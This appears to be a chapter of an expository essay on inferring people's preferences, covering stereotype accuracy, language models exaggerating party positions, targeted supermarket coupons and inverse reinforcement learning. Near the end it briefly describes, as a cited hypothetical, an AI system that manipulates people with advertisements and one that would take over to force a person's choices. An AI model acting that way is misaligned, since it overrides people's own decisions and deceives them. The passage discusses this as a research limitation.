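Ahler and Sood suspect that having to write down a number makes people reconsider how they picture the group, which would explain why estimating alone seemed to have some effect. It also makes sense that the correction had a limited effect on policy beliefs, since someone can learn that very few Republicans are rich and still believe that most of them want lower taxes for the rich. Telling people what the group prefers would be a more direct way to correct a group prior about preferences.

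### Evidence that stereotypes are accurate

Other psychologists think that research on stereotypes has overemphasised errors. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) reviewed more than 50 studies that compared beliefs about groups with measured facts. Participants' average beliefs about race or gender nearly always correlated with the facts at above 0.5. Individuals' beliefs were less accurate, especially about race. When people were wrong about differences between demographic groups, they underestimated them more often than they exaggerated them, which is evidence against the claim that stereotypes always exaggerate. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for exaggeration is stronger for politics and age than for race and gender.

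Jussim and his co-authors agree that Americans exaggerate political differences, typically by at least half a standard deviation, but point out that people usually know which differences are large and which are small. Both can be true because a correlation does not measure how far beliefs are from the facts. If someone believed every difference between the parties was twice its real size, their beliefs would still correlate perfectly with the truth. The eight believed shares in Ahler and Sood's table correlate with the real ones at about 0.64, well above the 0.40 that Jussim and his co-authors count as accurate. But the believed shares average 38%, while the real ones average 18%. Only the estimates for evangelicals and Southerners meet Jussim and his co-authors' other standard, which requires a belief to be within ten percentage points of the truth.

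The size of the error matters more when a belief about a group is used as a prior for one member than when it is used to compare groups. A campaign that only wants to know which party has more union members can use a belief that gets the order right. To estimate how likely one Democrat is to belong to a union, it needs the percentage of Democrats who do, and people's average guess is almost four times the actual figure.

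Jussim and his co-authors argue that a belief about a group's average can be true even if it does not describe every member, just as Alaska can be colder than Massachusetts on average despite a cold day in Boston. They treat whether people apply the average to everyone as a separate question, and the experiments they review suggest that people mostly do not. Useful information about a person strongly influenced participants' judgments, with an average correlation of 0.70. The influence of stereotypes averaged 0.10 or less, rising to 0.25 when participants knew nothing else about the person. People therefore do something like shrinkage, relying less on the group as they learn more about the individual. These figures do not show whether people give the group the right weight, or whether their beliefs about it are accurate.

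Bian and Cimpian, also psychologists, argue that when people judge individuals, their beliefs about percentages may matter less than looser generalisations about the group. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", from generic ones, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept the generic statement even though almost no mosquitoes carry the virus, and reject "books are paperbacks" even though most books are. When people hear a generic statement about an unfamiliar category, most assume it applies to more than 90% of its members.

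In one study that Bian and Cimpian describe, people's expectations about an unfamiliar member of a category depended on both the generic statements they accepted and the percentages they gave, but the effect of the generic statements was 53% larger. Someone who accepts the statement "Republicans are rich" could therefore expect the next Republican they meet to be rich, even if they correctly say that few Republicans are. Bian and Cimpian call their conclusion bold and say it needs more research. If they are right, studies that ask people for percentages may overstate how accurately people judge individuals.

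### Language models and party positions

Language models learn from text people wrote, so they may learn the same exaggerations. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on ten questions from the American National Election Studies. They compared each model's answers with the views of the parties' supporters and with what human respondents had said about the parties.

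The researchers measured how far the answers shifted a party's position away from the other side, as a multiple of the real gap between the parties' supporters. The average shift was 0.44 for human respondents and ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3 8B) to 1.66 (GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro) for the models, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If both parties' positions shifted by the average amount, the gap would be 1.9 times its real size in people's answers and 2.8 times in GPT-4's. These averages are imprecise, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 2.2. The questions were again about parties instead of their supporters, but this does not explain why the models exaggerated more, because people and models answered the same questions.

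Results on a separate questionnaire about moral values were less consistent. Five models exaggerated the differences between the parties' supporters on average, by 0.02 to 0.90 times the real gap, while Llama 3 8B understated them.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about this kind of error, asking for reasons, and asking for revised answers. They measured how much a model overemphasised a party's most distinctive answer compared with how common that answer really was. On the election questions, GPT-4's score dropped from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for real survey responses. But Llama 3 8B already scored below the real responses, at 11, and the warning raised its score to 17. The measure covers only the most distinctive answer, so a model's score can improve without its estimate of the party's average becoming more accurate.

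All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may exaggerate more or less. If a survey already covers a question, a developer can use it instead of a model's impression of a typical Republican, because the survey gives the real average and shows how much Republicans differ from each other.

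## Supermarket coupons: purchase history against demographics

Even an accurate survey of a group may add little once somebody has watched the person choose. Supermarkets are a good place to measure how little, because the earnings from targeted coupons show what each kind of information is worth. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, calculated how much more a manufacturer would earn by tailoring coupons to individual households, depending on what it knew about them. Targeted marketing had assumed that customers fall into uniform segments and that demographics identify each customer's segment. In the shrinkage formula, this assumption sets the spread within each group close to zero.

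### A set of weights for each household

In the model, each household has its own weights for how much it likes each brand and how strongly it reacts to prices and promotions. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, use a version with the same choice rule that Lucas and colleagues applied to Squirrel's red discs, except that a shopper can also buy nothing:

value of brand j = liking for j − b × (price of j) + effects of advertising and display

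chance of buying j = exp(value of j) / (1 + sum of exp(value) over all brands)

Here b is the household's price weight. The 1 stands for buying nothing, which has a value of zero. The weights come from a normal distribution:

weights of household i ~ Normal(Δ × demographics of i, V)

Δ contains the average effect of each demographic on each weight, such as the effect of family size on the price weight. V measures how much the weights differ among households with the same demographics, like T in the dinner example. The hierarchical model estimates Δ and V from the purchases of all the households, and shrinks each household's weights towards the prediction from its demographics. Trips without a purchase are also evidence, because a coupon probably won't tempt a household that walks past a discounted jar every week.

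### Choosing the coupon

The manufacturer gives each household the coupon with the highest expected profit, averaged over the household's possible weights. Suppose a jar of mayonnaise costs $2.00 to make and sells for $4.79, or $3.00 with a coupon. The profit is $2.79 at full price and $1.00 with the coupon, so the coupon raises expected profit only if it makes the household more than about 2.8 times as likely to buy.

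Suppose also that half of all households are loyal buyers, who buy a jar on 5% of trips at full price and 6% at the discount. The other half are bargain hunters, who buy on 1% of trips at full price and 12% at the discount. The shop offers the discount on one trip in five. The table shows the expected profit from one household, in cents per shopping trip.

| What the manufacturer knows | Chance of a bargain hunter | Profit without coupon | Profit with coupon | Send coupon? |
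|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 8.4 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Its age group is 60% bargain hunters | 60% | 7.3 | 9.6 | Yes |
| It bought one jar, at an unknown price | 38% | 9.7 | 8.3 | No |
| It bought one jar at $4.79 | 17% | 12.1 | 7.0 | No |
| It bought one jar at $3.00 | 67% | 6.5 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Same age group, and one jar at $4.79 | 23% | 11.4 | 7.4 | No |

In this example, one purchase at full price outweighs the shopper's age group. The price matters as much as the purchase, because buying the same jar at $4.79 or at $3.00 leads to opposite decisions. Rossi and colleagues therefore distinguished between records with prices and promotions, records of products alone, and a single purchase.

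Rossi and Allenby warn against replacing these probabilities with one best guess. If the manufacturer assumed that the buyer of the $3.00 jar was certainly a bargain hunter, it would expect 12 cents from the coupon instead of 10. It would still make the right decision here, but it would overestimate the value of its data.

### What each source was worth in 1996

Rossi and colleagues compared targeted coupons with a blanket coupon, which goes to everybody. Targeting based on even a fairly short purchase history produced 2.5 times the blanket coupon's net revenue gain. Targeting based on one observed purchase per household produced 1.5 times the blanket coupon's gain. The most popular electronic coupon systems of the time used only one purchase, so they missed much of the possible gain.

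Demographics helped much less than purchase history. The 1996 study used income, family size, employment, retirement and whether a single mother headed the household. According to Smith and colleagues, it found that such variables have limited value for the profitability of personalised prices.

However, Rossi and colleagues produced these figures by using the same demand model to choose the coupons and to predict how much they would earn. A model that exaggerates the differences between households would lead them to choose unsuitable coupons and also to predict that those coupons would do well.

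### A test with mayonnaise

Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating profits from what households actually bought. Their data covered 95,949 shopping trips by 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, between January 2011 and October 2012. The households bought mayonnaise 3,394 times, an average of about six times each. The researchers studied the choice facing Hellmann's, the leading brand, which could charge a household $4.79 or send it a coupon lowering the price to $3.00. They fitted ten models to the first 15 months of data, used each model to decide which households should get a coupon, and tested these decisions on the last seven months.

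The coupons were hypothetical, but the shops had sometimes charged everyone $4.79 and sometimes $3.00. For each household, the researchers kept only the trips on which the shop's price matched the price the model would have assigned. They then divided the profit by the probability of that price, to make up for the trips they had excluded.

Suppose a household made eight trips at full price and two at the discount, and bought one jar at each price. Using the $2.00 cost again, the estimated profit without a coupon is $2.79 / 0.8 / 10, or about 35 cents per trip. With a coupon, it is $1.00 / 0.2 / 10, or 50 cents. One household's result is mostly luck, but the average over hundreds of households is more reliable.

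The method requires the timing of discounts to be unrelated to who is shopping. Smith and colleagues checked this and found that neither demographics nor purchase histories predicted whether a household would encounter a discount. The method also counts only today's profit, which probably makes coupons look more profitable than they are, because shoppers can stockpile. Mayonnaise keeps for months, so someone who buys a $3.00 jar today may skip a $4.79 jar later.

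Hellmann's would have earned an estimated 5.50 cents per household per trip with no coupons and 6.45 cents with a blanket coupon. The table gives the estimates for six of the models.

| Model | Five demographics | Fifteen demographics | Fifteen demographics and purchase summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | 7.53 | 7.48 | not needed |
| Same choice rule, no individual weights | 5.74 | 5.77 | 7.14 |
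| Neural network | 5.87 | 6.35 | 7.41 |
| Lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) | 5.77 | 6.53 | 7.27 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the most similar cases) | 4.47 | 6.00 | 7.07 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 5.24 | 5.60 | 6.33 |

The hierarchical model uses each household's purchases in every column, so it needs no separate summaries of them. Its versions earned 13% to 16.7% more than the blanket coupon. The machine-learning models ranged from a 30.7% loss to a 14.9% gain, depending mostly on whether they had purchase data.

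With only the original five demographics, none of the seven machine-learning models beat the blanket coupon, and four earned less than sending no coupons. With ten more demographics, including age, education and the number of cats, dogs and televisions, the best of these models beat the blanket coupon by less than 2%.

The first two rows show most clearly how much a household's own purchases add. Both models use the same choice rule and the same five demographics, but only the hierarchical model has individual weights, and it earned 7.53 cents compared with 5.74 for the other. Once the machine-learning models had purchase data, demographics seemed to add nothing, and removing them slightly improved profits in five of the seven. The standard errors, about 0.4 cents, are too large to tell whether the hierarchical model did better than the neural network with purchase data. But purchase data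 improved the results of every model that needed it.

Demographics could do harm because the models had to estimate group averages from 581 households and probably fitted some patterns that were due to chance, a risk that blanket coupons avoid. A correct group prior should still help when nothing else is known.

The 16.7% gain is not directly comparable with the 1996 result, because Smith and colleagues compared total profits, while Rossi and colleagues compared the gains from sending coupons. In the mayonnaise data, compared with sending no coupons, the blanket coupon raised profit by 0.95 cents and the best hierarchical model raised it by 2.03 cents, or 2.1 times as much. This ratio is close to the earlier 2.5, although it is imprecise and the studies differ in other ways.

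Both results concern households with a purchase record. Smith and colleagues excluded anyone who had bought mayonnaise fewer than three times, so their test does not show how useful demographics are for a new customer. *Predicting Coupon Use from Shopper Demographic and Behavioral Characteristics*, Park and Gomez's survey of grocery shoppers in the north-eastern United States, also found that behaviour, such as what people read and how they economised, predicted regular coupon use better than demographics did, except for online coupons.

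The estimates also assume that competitors do not respond. According to *Competitive Coupon Targeting*, a mathematical analysis of competition, rival firms face a prisoner's dilemma if they can all aim coupons at people who switch brands. Each firm has a reason to target these shoppers, but the firms would earn more if none did. Shoppers do not necessarily gain from accurate targeting either, since the households that like a brand most tend to pay full price.

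### Why better predictions did not mean better coupons

Smith and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted purchases. They used the hit probability, the average probability a model assigned to what the household did. Across all the models, hit probability had a correlation of −0.08 with profit, and log-likelihood, another standard measure of fit, had a correlation of 0.08.

The random forest with five demographics had the best hit probability, 0.941, but its coupons earned less than sending no coupons would have. The most profitable hierarchical model had a hit probability of 0.929.

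The likely reason is that households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of trips. A model that gave every household a 96% chance of buying nothing, whatever the price, would score about 0.92, which is almost as good as the real models, but it would be useless for choosing coupons. The manufacturer needs to know how much a lower price changes a small chance of buying, and estimating this well has little effect on the score. Smith and colleagues rebalanced the data so that half of the cases were purchases, but this lowered profits for six of the seven machine-learning models with full data.

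The same problem can arise whenever someone judges a model of preferences by how often it predicts what people do. If most behaviour is routine, a model can predict it well and still be wrong about how people would respond to a new option.

### Different shoppers in one household

A household's record can combine the choices of several people. Bruno, Cebollada and Chintagunta, in *Targeting Mr. or Mrs. Smith*, extended the hierarchical model to individual shoppers within a household. According to Chicago Booth, they used almost 20,000 households' purchases of coffee, pudding, bleach, dishwashing liquid and paper towels at a large European retailer over six months in 2007.

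Differences in brand preference within a household were about 20–30% as large as those between households, and the figure for price sensitivity was similar or slightly lower. But in most cases, members of the same household reacted to promotions as differently as people from different households did. A shopper's own past purchases also predicted their next brand much better than purchases by anyone in the household did.

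The household average therefore works like a group prior for each member. It is a fairly good guide to which coffee somebody will buy, but a poor guide to whether a special offer will tempt them. Bruno and his co-authors estimate that targeting individuals instead of households would raise the additional revenue from promotions by more than 50%. This figure comes from their own model's estimates, so it needs the same caution as the 1996 results.

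Rossi and Allenby point out that purchase records show what people bought, not what they consumed. The difference is obvious with dog food but harder to notice when a parent who dislikes mayonnaise buys it every month for a teenager.

### Prices and promotions on the day

A purchase also reflects the offers in the shop that day. In the mayonnaise data, households that had often bought on discount were more likely to get a coupon under all eight models that Smith and colleagues compared on this point. But a discount on Hellmann's always came with feature advertising and nearly always with a special display. Someone who bought a $3.00 jar might have wanted to save money, or might just have noticed the display. The researchers assumed that a coupon would have the combined effect of the discount, the advertising and the display, but a coupon kept at home may have less effect.

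The offers a household sees also limit what its purchases can reveal. One of the two chains never discounted Cain's, a smaller brand, while the other did so in 16% of weeks. A household that shopped only at the first chain could not show whether it would switch from Hellmann's to Cain's for a discount.

Recording prices and promotions solves part of this problem, but the reason for a purchase can also change from one trip to the next. Rossi and Allenby describe evidence that people's brand preferences depend on the occasion and what they need the product for. Someone might buy the cheapest mayonnaise for a school picnic and a favourite brand for themselves. Averaging these purchases gives a moderate liking for both brands, which is wrong on each occasion.

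### From groceries to other preferences

Rossi and Allenby cite evidence that a household's sensitivity to prices and promotions is similar across product categories. Its mayonnaise purchases could therefore help predict how it will respond to a coffee coupon, though they would reveal much less about which coffee it likes.

Demographics are more useful when they are closely related to the preference. Age and income are weakly related to the choice between brands of mayonnaise, but owning a dog is strongly related to buying dog food. Demographics are also more useful when there are few past choices to learn from. Groceries are unusual because people choose repeatedly between the same few options and shops record the prices. Nobody has a comparable record for choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, so a forecaster has to rely more on the prior or ask the person.

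To target a coupon, Hellmann's only needs to know whether a household will buy at $3.00. It can earn the same profit whether the household loves mayonnaise, is short of money or buys it out of habit. Someone who wanted to help that household would need to know which of these was true.

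## What a choice leaves open: lunches, restaurants and the limits of behaviour as evidence

People often infer each other's preferences from little evidence. Suppose a colleague orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only one with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) propose that people reason backwards from a choice, using a rough idea of how preferences lead to choices to work out which preferences would have made it likely.

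The researchers call this *inverse decision-making*. In their model, each item in a box has a utility, a number for how much the person likes it, and the box's utility is the sum of its items' utilities. The chance of choosing each box follows the Luce-Shepard rule that Lucas and colleagues applied to Squirrel's red discs, and the model uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities from the choice.

### What the rejected options reveal

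Jern and colleagues work through a simple case in which an item has a utility of 2 for people who like it a lot and 1 for people who like it a little, and 40% of people like any particular item a lot. Suppose the colleague takes an eggplant sandwich over an apple. Someone who likes eggplant a lot makes this choice 64% of the time, averaging over how much she might like apples, and someone who likes it a little makes it 41% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the prior probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.26 and 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.25, so the chance that she likes eggplant a lot rises from 40% to 51%.

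The table puts their other results in terms of lunches. The last row applies the same formula to a fifth choice.

| Box she chose | Boxes she rejected | Chance that she likes eggplant a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Eggplant sandwich and cookie | Eggplant sandwich and apple | 40% |
| Eggplant sandwich and cookie | Apple | 45% |
| Eggplant sandwich | Apple | 51% |
| Eggplant sandwich | Apple; cookie (two boxes) | 56% |
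| Eggplant sandwich | Apple, cookie, cake and crisps (one box) | 63% |

She eats an eggplant sandwich in every row. In the first, she would have got one whatever she chose, so we can't tell from her order whether she likes eggplant. In the second, she could have been choosing for the cookie. In the last, she gave up four other things, which is hard to explain unless she likes eggplant.

The prior matters here too. If only 10% of people liked eggplant a lot, the order in the fourth row would raise the chance to 17% instead of 56%.

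To see whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. Half of the students saw choices between bags of candy and sorted them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular candy. Their average order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the model's, although the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. The other students sorted choices between sets of electric shocks, with a correlation of 0.90. The students disagreed more about shocks, and for 21 of the 39 whose answers the researchers analysed, one simple feature of the choices predicted the order better than the model did.

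Another experiment tested whether people expect others to always choose what they like best. If they did, they would learn nothing from seeing someone make the same choice again. But the 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference, so they seem to allow for some randomness in how others choose.

These experiments show how people take the rejected options into account, but not how they combine a choice with a prior. Participants had no information about which candies were popular, and the model gave every candy the same prior.

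### Using one's own tastes as a prior

One's own preferences are an obvious source for a prior. According to Lucas and colleagues, children younger than about 18 months seem to assume that everybody likes what they like. Older children use similarity more selectively. In an experiment by Fawcett and Markson, children watched two adults, one of whom shared their taste in toys. Each adult then looked at a new toy that the children could not see and called it her favourite. The children usually chose the toy that the adult with similar tastes had praised. They did the same when the first objects were toys and the new ones were books, but not when the categories were as far apart as food and television shows. The children were predicting one person's preferences from another's, much as an online shop recommends what similar customers bought.

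Adults also use their own tastes, with mixed results. For *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016) invented 32 films that differed in mood, setting and genre. Participants watched a stranger choose between pairs of films, then predicted the stranger's choices among films that neither had seen. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical model given the same choices was right 59% of the time.

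The strangers were hard to predict. Even when the researchers fitted the model to half of a person's choices, it predicted only 61% of the rest. In a separate experiment, participants predicted 77% of the choices of a simulated person with perfectly consistent tastes, though they also had keywords describing each film. Many participants in the first group seemed to rely entirely on the stranger's choices, and fewer seemed to rely entirely on their own tastes. Vélez and colleagues caution that these strategies are hard to tell apart when the participant and the stranger like the same things.

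*Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* explains that people's own preferences are a reasonable guide to other people's, because most people hold majority opinions on most things. Relying on one's own tastes amounts to forming a prior about the population from a sample of one. In the study's simulations, the advantage of doing this was small and depended on how people used their preferences. Evidence gradually replaced preferences that acted only as a prior, but when preferences also biased the final answer directly, the bias persisted however much evidence there was.

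### Alice and the doughnut shop

A lunch order takes one step, but when a choice takes several, a person can learn something new or change her mind along the way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, but on the way she passes the more distant doughnut branch and goes in.

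Alice went to the farther doughnut branch when she could have gone to the nearer one or kept walking to the café, so neither wanting a doughnut nor wanting to eat at the café is enough to explain her choice. She might prefer the farther branch's doughnuts, she might not know that the nearer branch is open, or she might have given in to temptation on her way to the café.

Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes a reward lose value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that:

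value now = utility / (1 + k × delay)

A person who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose a doughnut has a utility of 6 for her and a meal at the café has a utility of 10. The nearer doughnut branch is 8 steps away, the second branch is 9 and the café is 11. With k = 1, the values at the start are 6/9 = 0.67, 6/10 = 0.60 and 10/12 = 0.83, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, two steps further on, is worth 10/3 = 3.3, so she eats the doughnut.

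Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she does not foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*, meaning she correctly predicts what she will do at the door. She takes a longer route that avoids the second branch. If that route is 13 steps long, the meal is worth 10/14 = 0.71 at the start, still more than a doughnut from the nearer branch is worth.

To infer preferences from a route, Evans and colleagues treated as unknown what the person likes, what she believes about the restaurants, how strongly she discounts, whether she foresees her own discounting and how random her choices are. Their program then calculated which combinations best explained the route. In the numerical example, if Alice is naive and makes no random errors, her café meal must have a utility between 8 and 18. Below 8, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut branch, and above 18, she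 would have walked past the second one. One trip that ended in a doughnut shop is therefore evidence that she likes the café more, provided temptation is the right explanation.

The inference would change if Beth wrongly believed the noodle shop was open. If it is closed and her route leads towards it, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that Alice or Beth was familiar with all the restaurants and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. Other participants, who knew neither fact, wrote their own explanations. Like the program, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation.

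In a third experiment, 50 participants saw somebody visit the doughnut shop twice and take Beth's detour to the café once. Counting visits would suggest that the person preferred doughnuts, as did a version of the model without temptation. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so participants could easily have been evenly split. The result is good evidence that people do more than count visits, but weak evidence that most would infer a preference for the café. It also can't show which answer was right, because the person had no real preferences to check the answers against.

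### When mistakes and uncertainty help

A mistake can reveal a preference that a sensible choice would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie in different directions near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour does not show her preference. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for her favourite, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn more about her preference than about the rational person's.

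*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows mathematically a related point about yes-or-no decisions in which people weigh one kind of mistake against another. The more uncertain the decision, the easier it is to infer how they weigh the mistakes. A doctor who sends home an obviously healthy patient reveals little about her priorities, but her decisions in borderline cases show how much she worries about missing an illness compared with ordering an unnecessary test. Under some conditions, the paper's method recovers the exact trade-off even if the person does not make the best possible decisions.

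Both results require the observer to know something about how people decide. If the observer mistook the optimist for a careful person, the same walk towards the hole would be misleading.

### Three absurd explanations that fit perfectly

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning name for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most of its methods assume that people are rational apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how people decide.

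They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, bad habits and mistakes. They also assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does. The observer must then find a reward function and a planner that together produce this behaviour.

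Three explanations fit any behaviour. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The second gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. The third sets every reward to 0 and uses a planner that always produces the person's actual behaviour. The table applies all three to Alice and includes the temptation explanation for comparison.

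| Explanation | What Alice wants | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does | She picks what she likes best | Making her usual behaviour easier |
| Fully anti-rational | To avoid everything she does | She picks what she likes least | Stopping her from doing any of it |
| No preferences | Nothing | She acts without any goal | Nothing, since all outcomes are equal |
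| Tempted | A meal at the café | She overvalues what is close | Getting her past the doughnut shop |

All four predict the same walk, so watching Alice for longer won't distinguish them. This is a more general form of the problem with the guest who ordered his food one notch too hot. The host could not learn that guest's true taste by seeing more of his orders.

Acting cautiously does not solve the problem either. Suppose a guest loves either hot or mild curry and hates the other, but the host doesn't know which. Whichever he serves could be the wrong one, and if he tosses a coin, his expected loss is still half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it could possibly lose.

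### Why simplicity does not help

When there are too many possible explanations, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The three absurd explanations are very simple by this measure.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Alice does is a million characters long. Any explanation of her behaviour must also reproduce it, so none can be much shorter. The fully rational explanation adds only a short routine that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program outputs, and the other two also add only a few lines. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length.

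A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects Alice. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Alice's behaviour alone does not determine how much of such a price reflects bias and how much reflects liking, so a full explanation has to add this.

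This last step is an informal argument, which the authors label a conjecture. The result about the three short explanations also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short.

A simpler part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse everything Alice wants in the realistic explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it aims for the opposite of its goal, the two changes cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The program becomes only slightly longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what somebody wants from its exact opposite.

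The anti-rational explanation of Alice is implausible, but two plausible explanations can conflict just as completely. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player has a full house that only one hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think the odds are in her favour. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. For this hand, the two motives are exact opposites. An observer who saw how she plays after glimpsing Bob's cards could probably tell which motive she has, but only if the observer already makes many assumptions about how people behave.

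Economists face a milder version of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the logarithm of how often a person takes each action is always a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly. If Alice buys doughnuts on two trips out of three, rewards of log(2/3) for doughnuts and log(1/3) for the café reproduce this under the Luce-Shepard rule. Adding the same number to both rewards predicts the same choices. Rewards that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another, so experiments that change the environment may help to choose between them.

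Such experiments help because the economists have already assumed how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a mathematical convention to select one of the many reward functions that fit, and notes that the selected function may not be the person's own if the assumed choice model is wrong. The claim in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice also depends on the assumed choice model being right.

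### Borrowing the assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest finding a minimal set to build into AI systems. The participants who thought Alice had given in to temptation were probably using such assumptions.

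One objection is that researchers would have to infer these assumptions from how people judge each other, and those judgments are also behaviour. Somebody who calls Alice weak-willed might believe it or might be repeating what people usually say, so researchers would have the same problem interpreting that judgment as they had interpreting Alice's choice.

Looking inside the person could avoid this. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for the poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Both call on this hand, but the code shows that only the first is written to win the money. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, which would be much harder to establish for parts of a human brain.

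The shared assumptions also vary more than the proposal might suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Developers would therefore have to decide whose assumptions to use.

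A further problem is that an AI system may influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the products. Even a system that knew exactly what Alice wanted, if it cared only about getting it for her, would have a reason to take over and force her past the doughnut shop. Their model has no term for her interest in making her own decisions.

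### Learning biases and connecting values

A system might learn people's biases from data instead of having them specified in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a flexible model to imitate how a person plans and used it to infer rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a model flexible enough to learn biases was also less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, and this inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible models with what researchers already know about human biases. The theorem supports this recommendation, because a system that learns the planner and the rewards together needs some assumption to separate them.

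*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) addresses another limit of behaviour as evidence. Most people have never had a chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. De Font-Reaulx is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

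An observer can infer some of a person's values from others. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and being healthy at 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 10% without a vaccination and 4% with one. The vaccination is then worth −100 × 0.04 − (−100 × 0.10) = 6 to her, even if she gets no pleasure from the injection. An observer who sees her getting vaccinated can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid the flu. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the observer might conclude only that Miriam likes being vaccinated, which would be little help in predicting whether she wants a different medicine.

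According to de Font-Reaulx, this would work better than population statistics for events that have never happened or that depend on one person's circumstances. Spotify can recommend an unfamiliar band because many other people have listened to it, but no such data exist for a new kind of catastrophe.

The scorpion example still depends on knowledge of the population, because the only reason to think a stranger values health is that nearly everyone does. It also assumes that people want what serves their other goals, so it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI system should act on what a person wants now or on what he would want if he knew the risks, as when someone wants to smoke because he wrongly thinks it is harmless.

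### Two priors instead of one

An observer therefore needs to know both what people tend to like and how they tend to decide. An error about either can permanently distort an inference about one person.

Suppose people who prefer doughnuts go to the doughnut shop on 90% of trips, as do people who prefer the café but usually give in to temptation. People who prefer the café and usually resist go to the doughnut shop on only 10% of trips. The table shows what four observers with different beliefs about people like Alice would conclude about her.

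| Share who prefer doughnuts | Share of café-lovers who usually give in | Chance that Alice prefers doughnuts after one doughnut trip | After many trips, 90% to the doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 91% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 56% | 71% |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 29% |

After many trips, every observer can rule out that Alice prefers the café and usually resists it. The two remaining explanations predict the same behaviour, so observers who started with different beliefs continue to disagree. In the dinner example, a wrong group mean had almost no effect after sixteen orders, but here its effect persists however many trips they observe.

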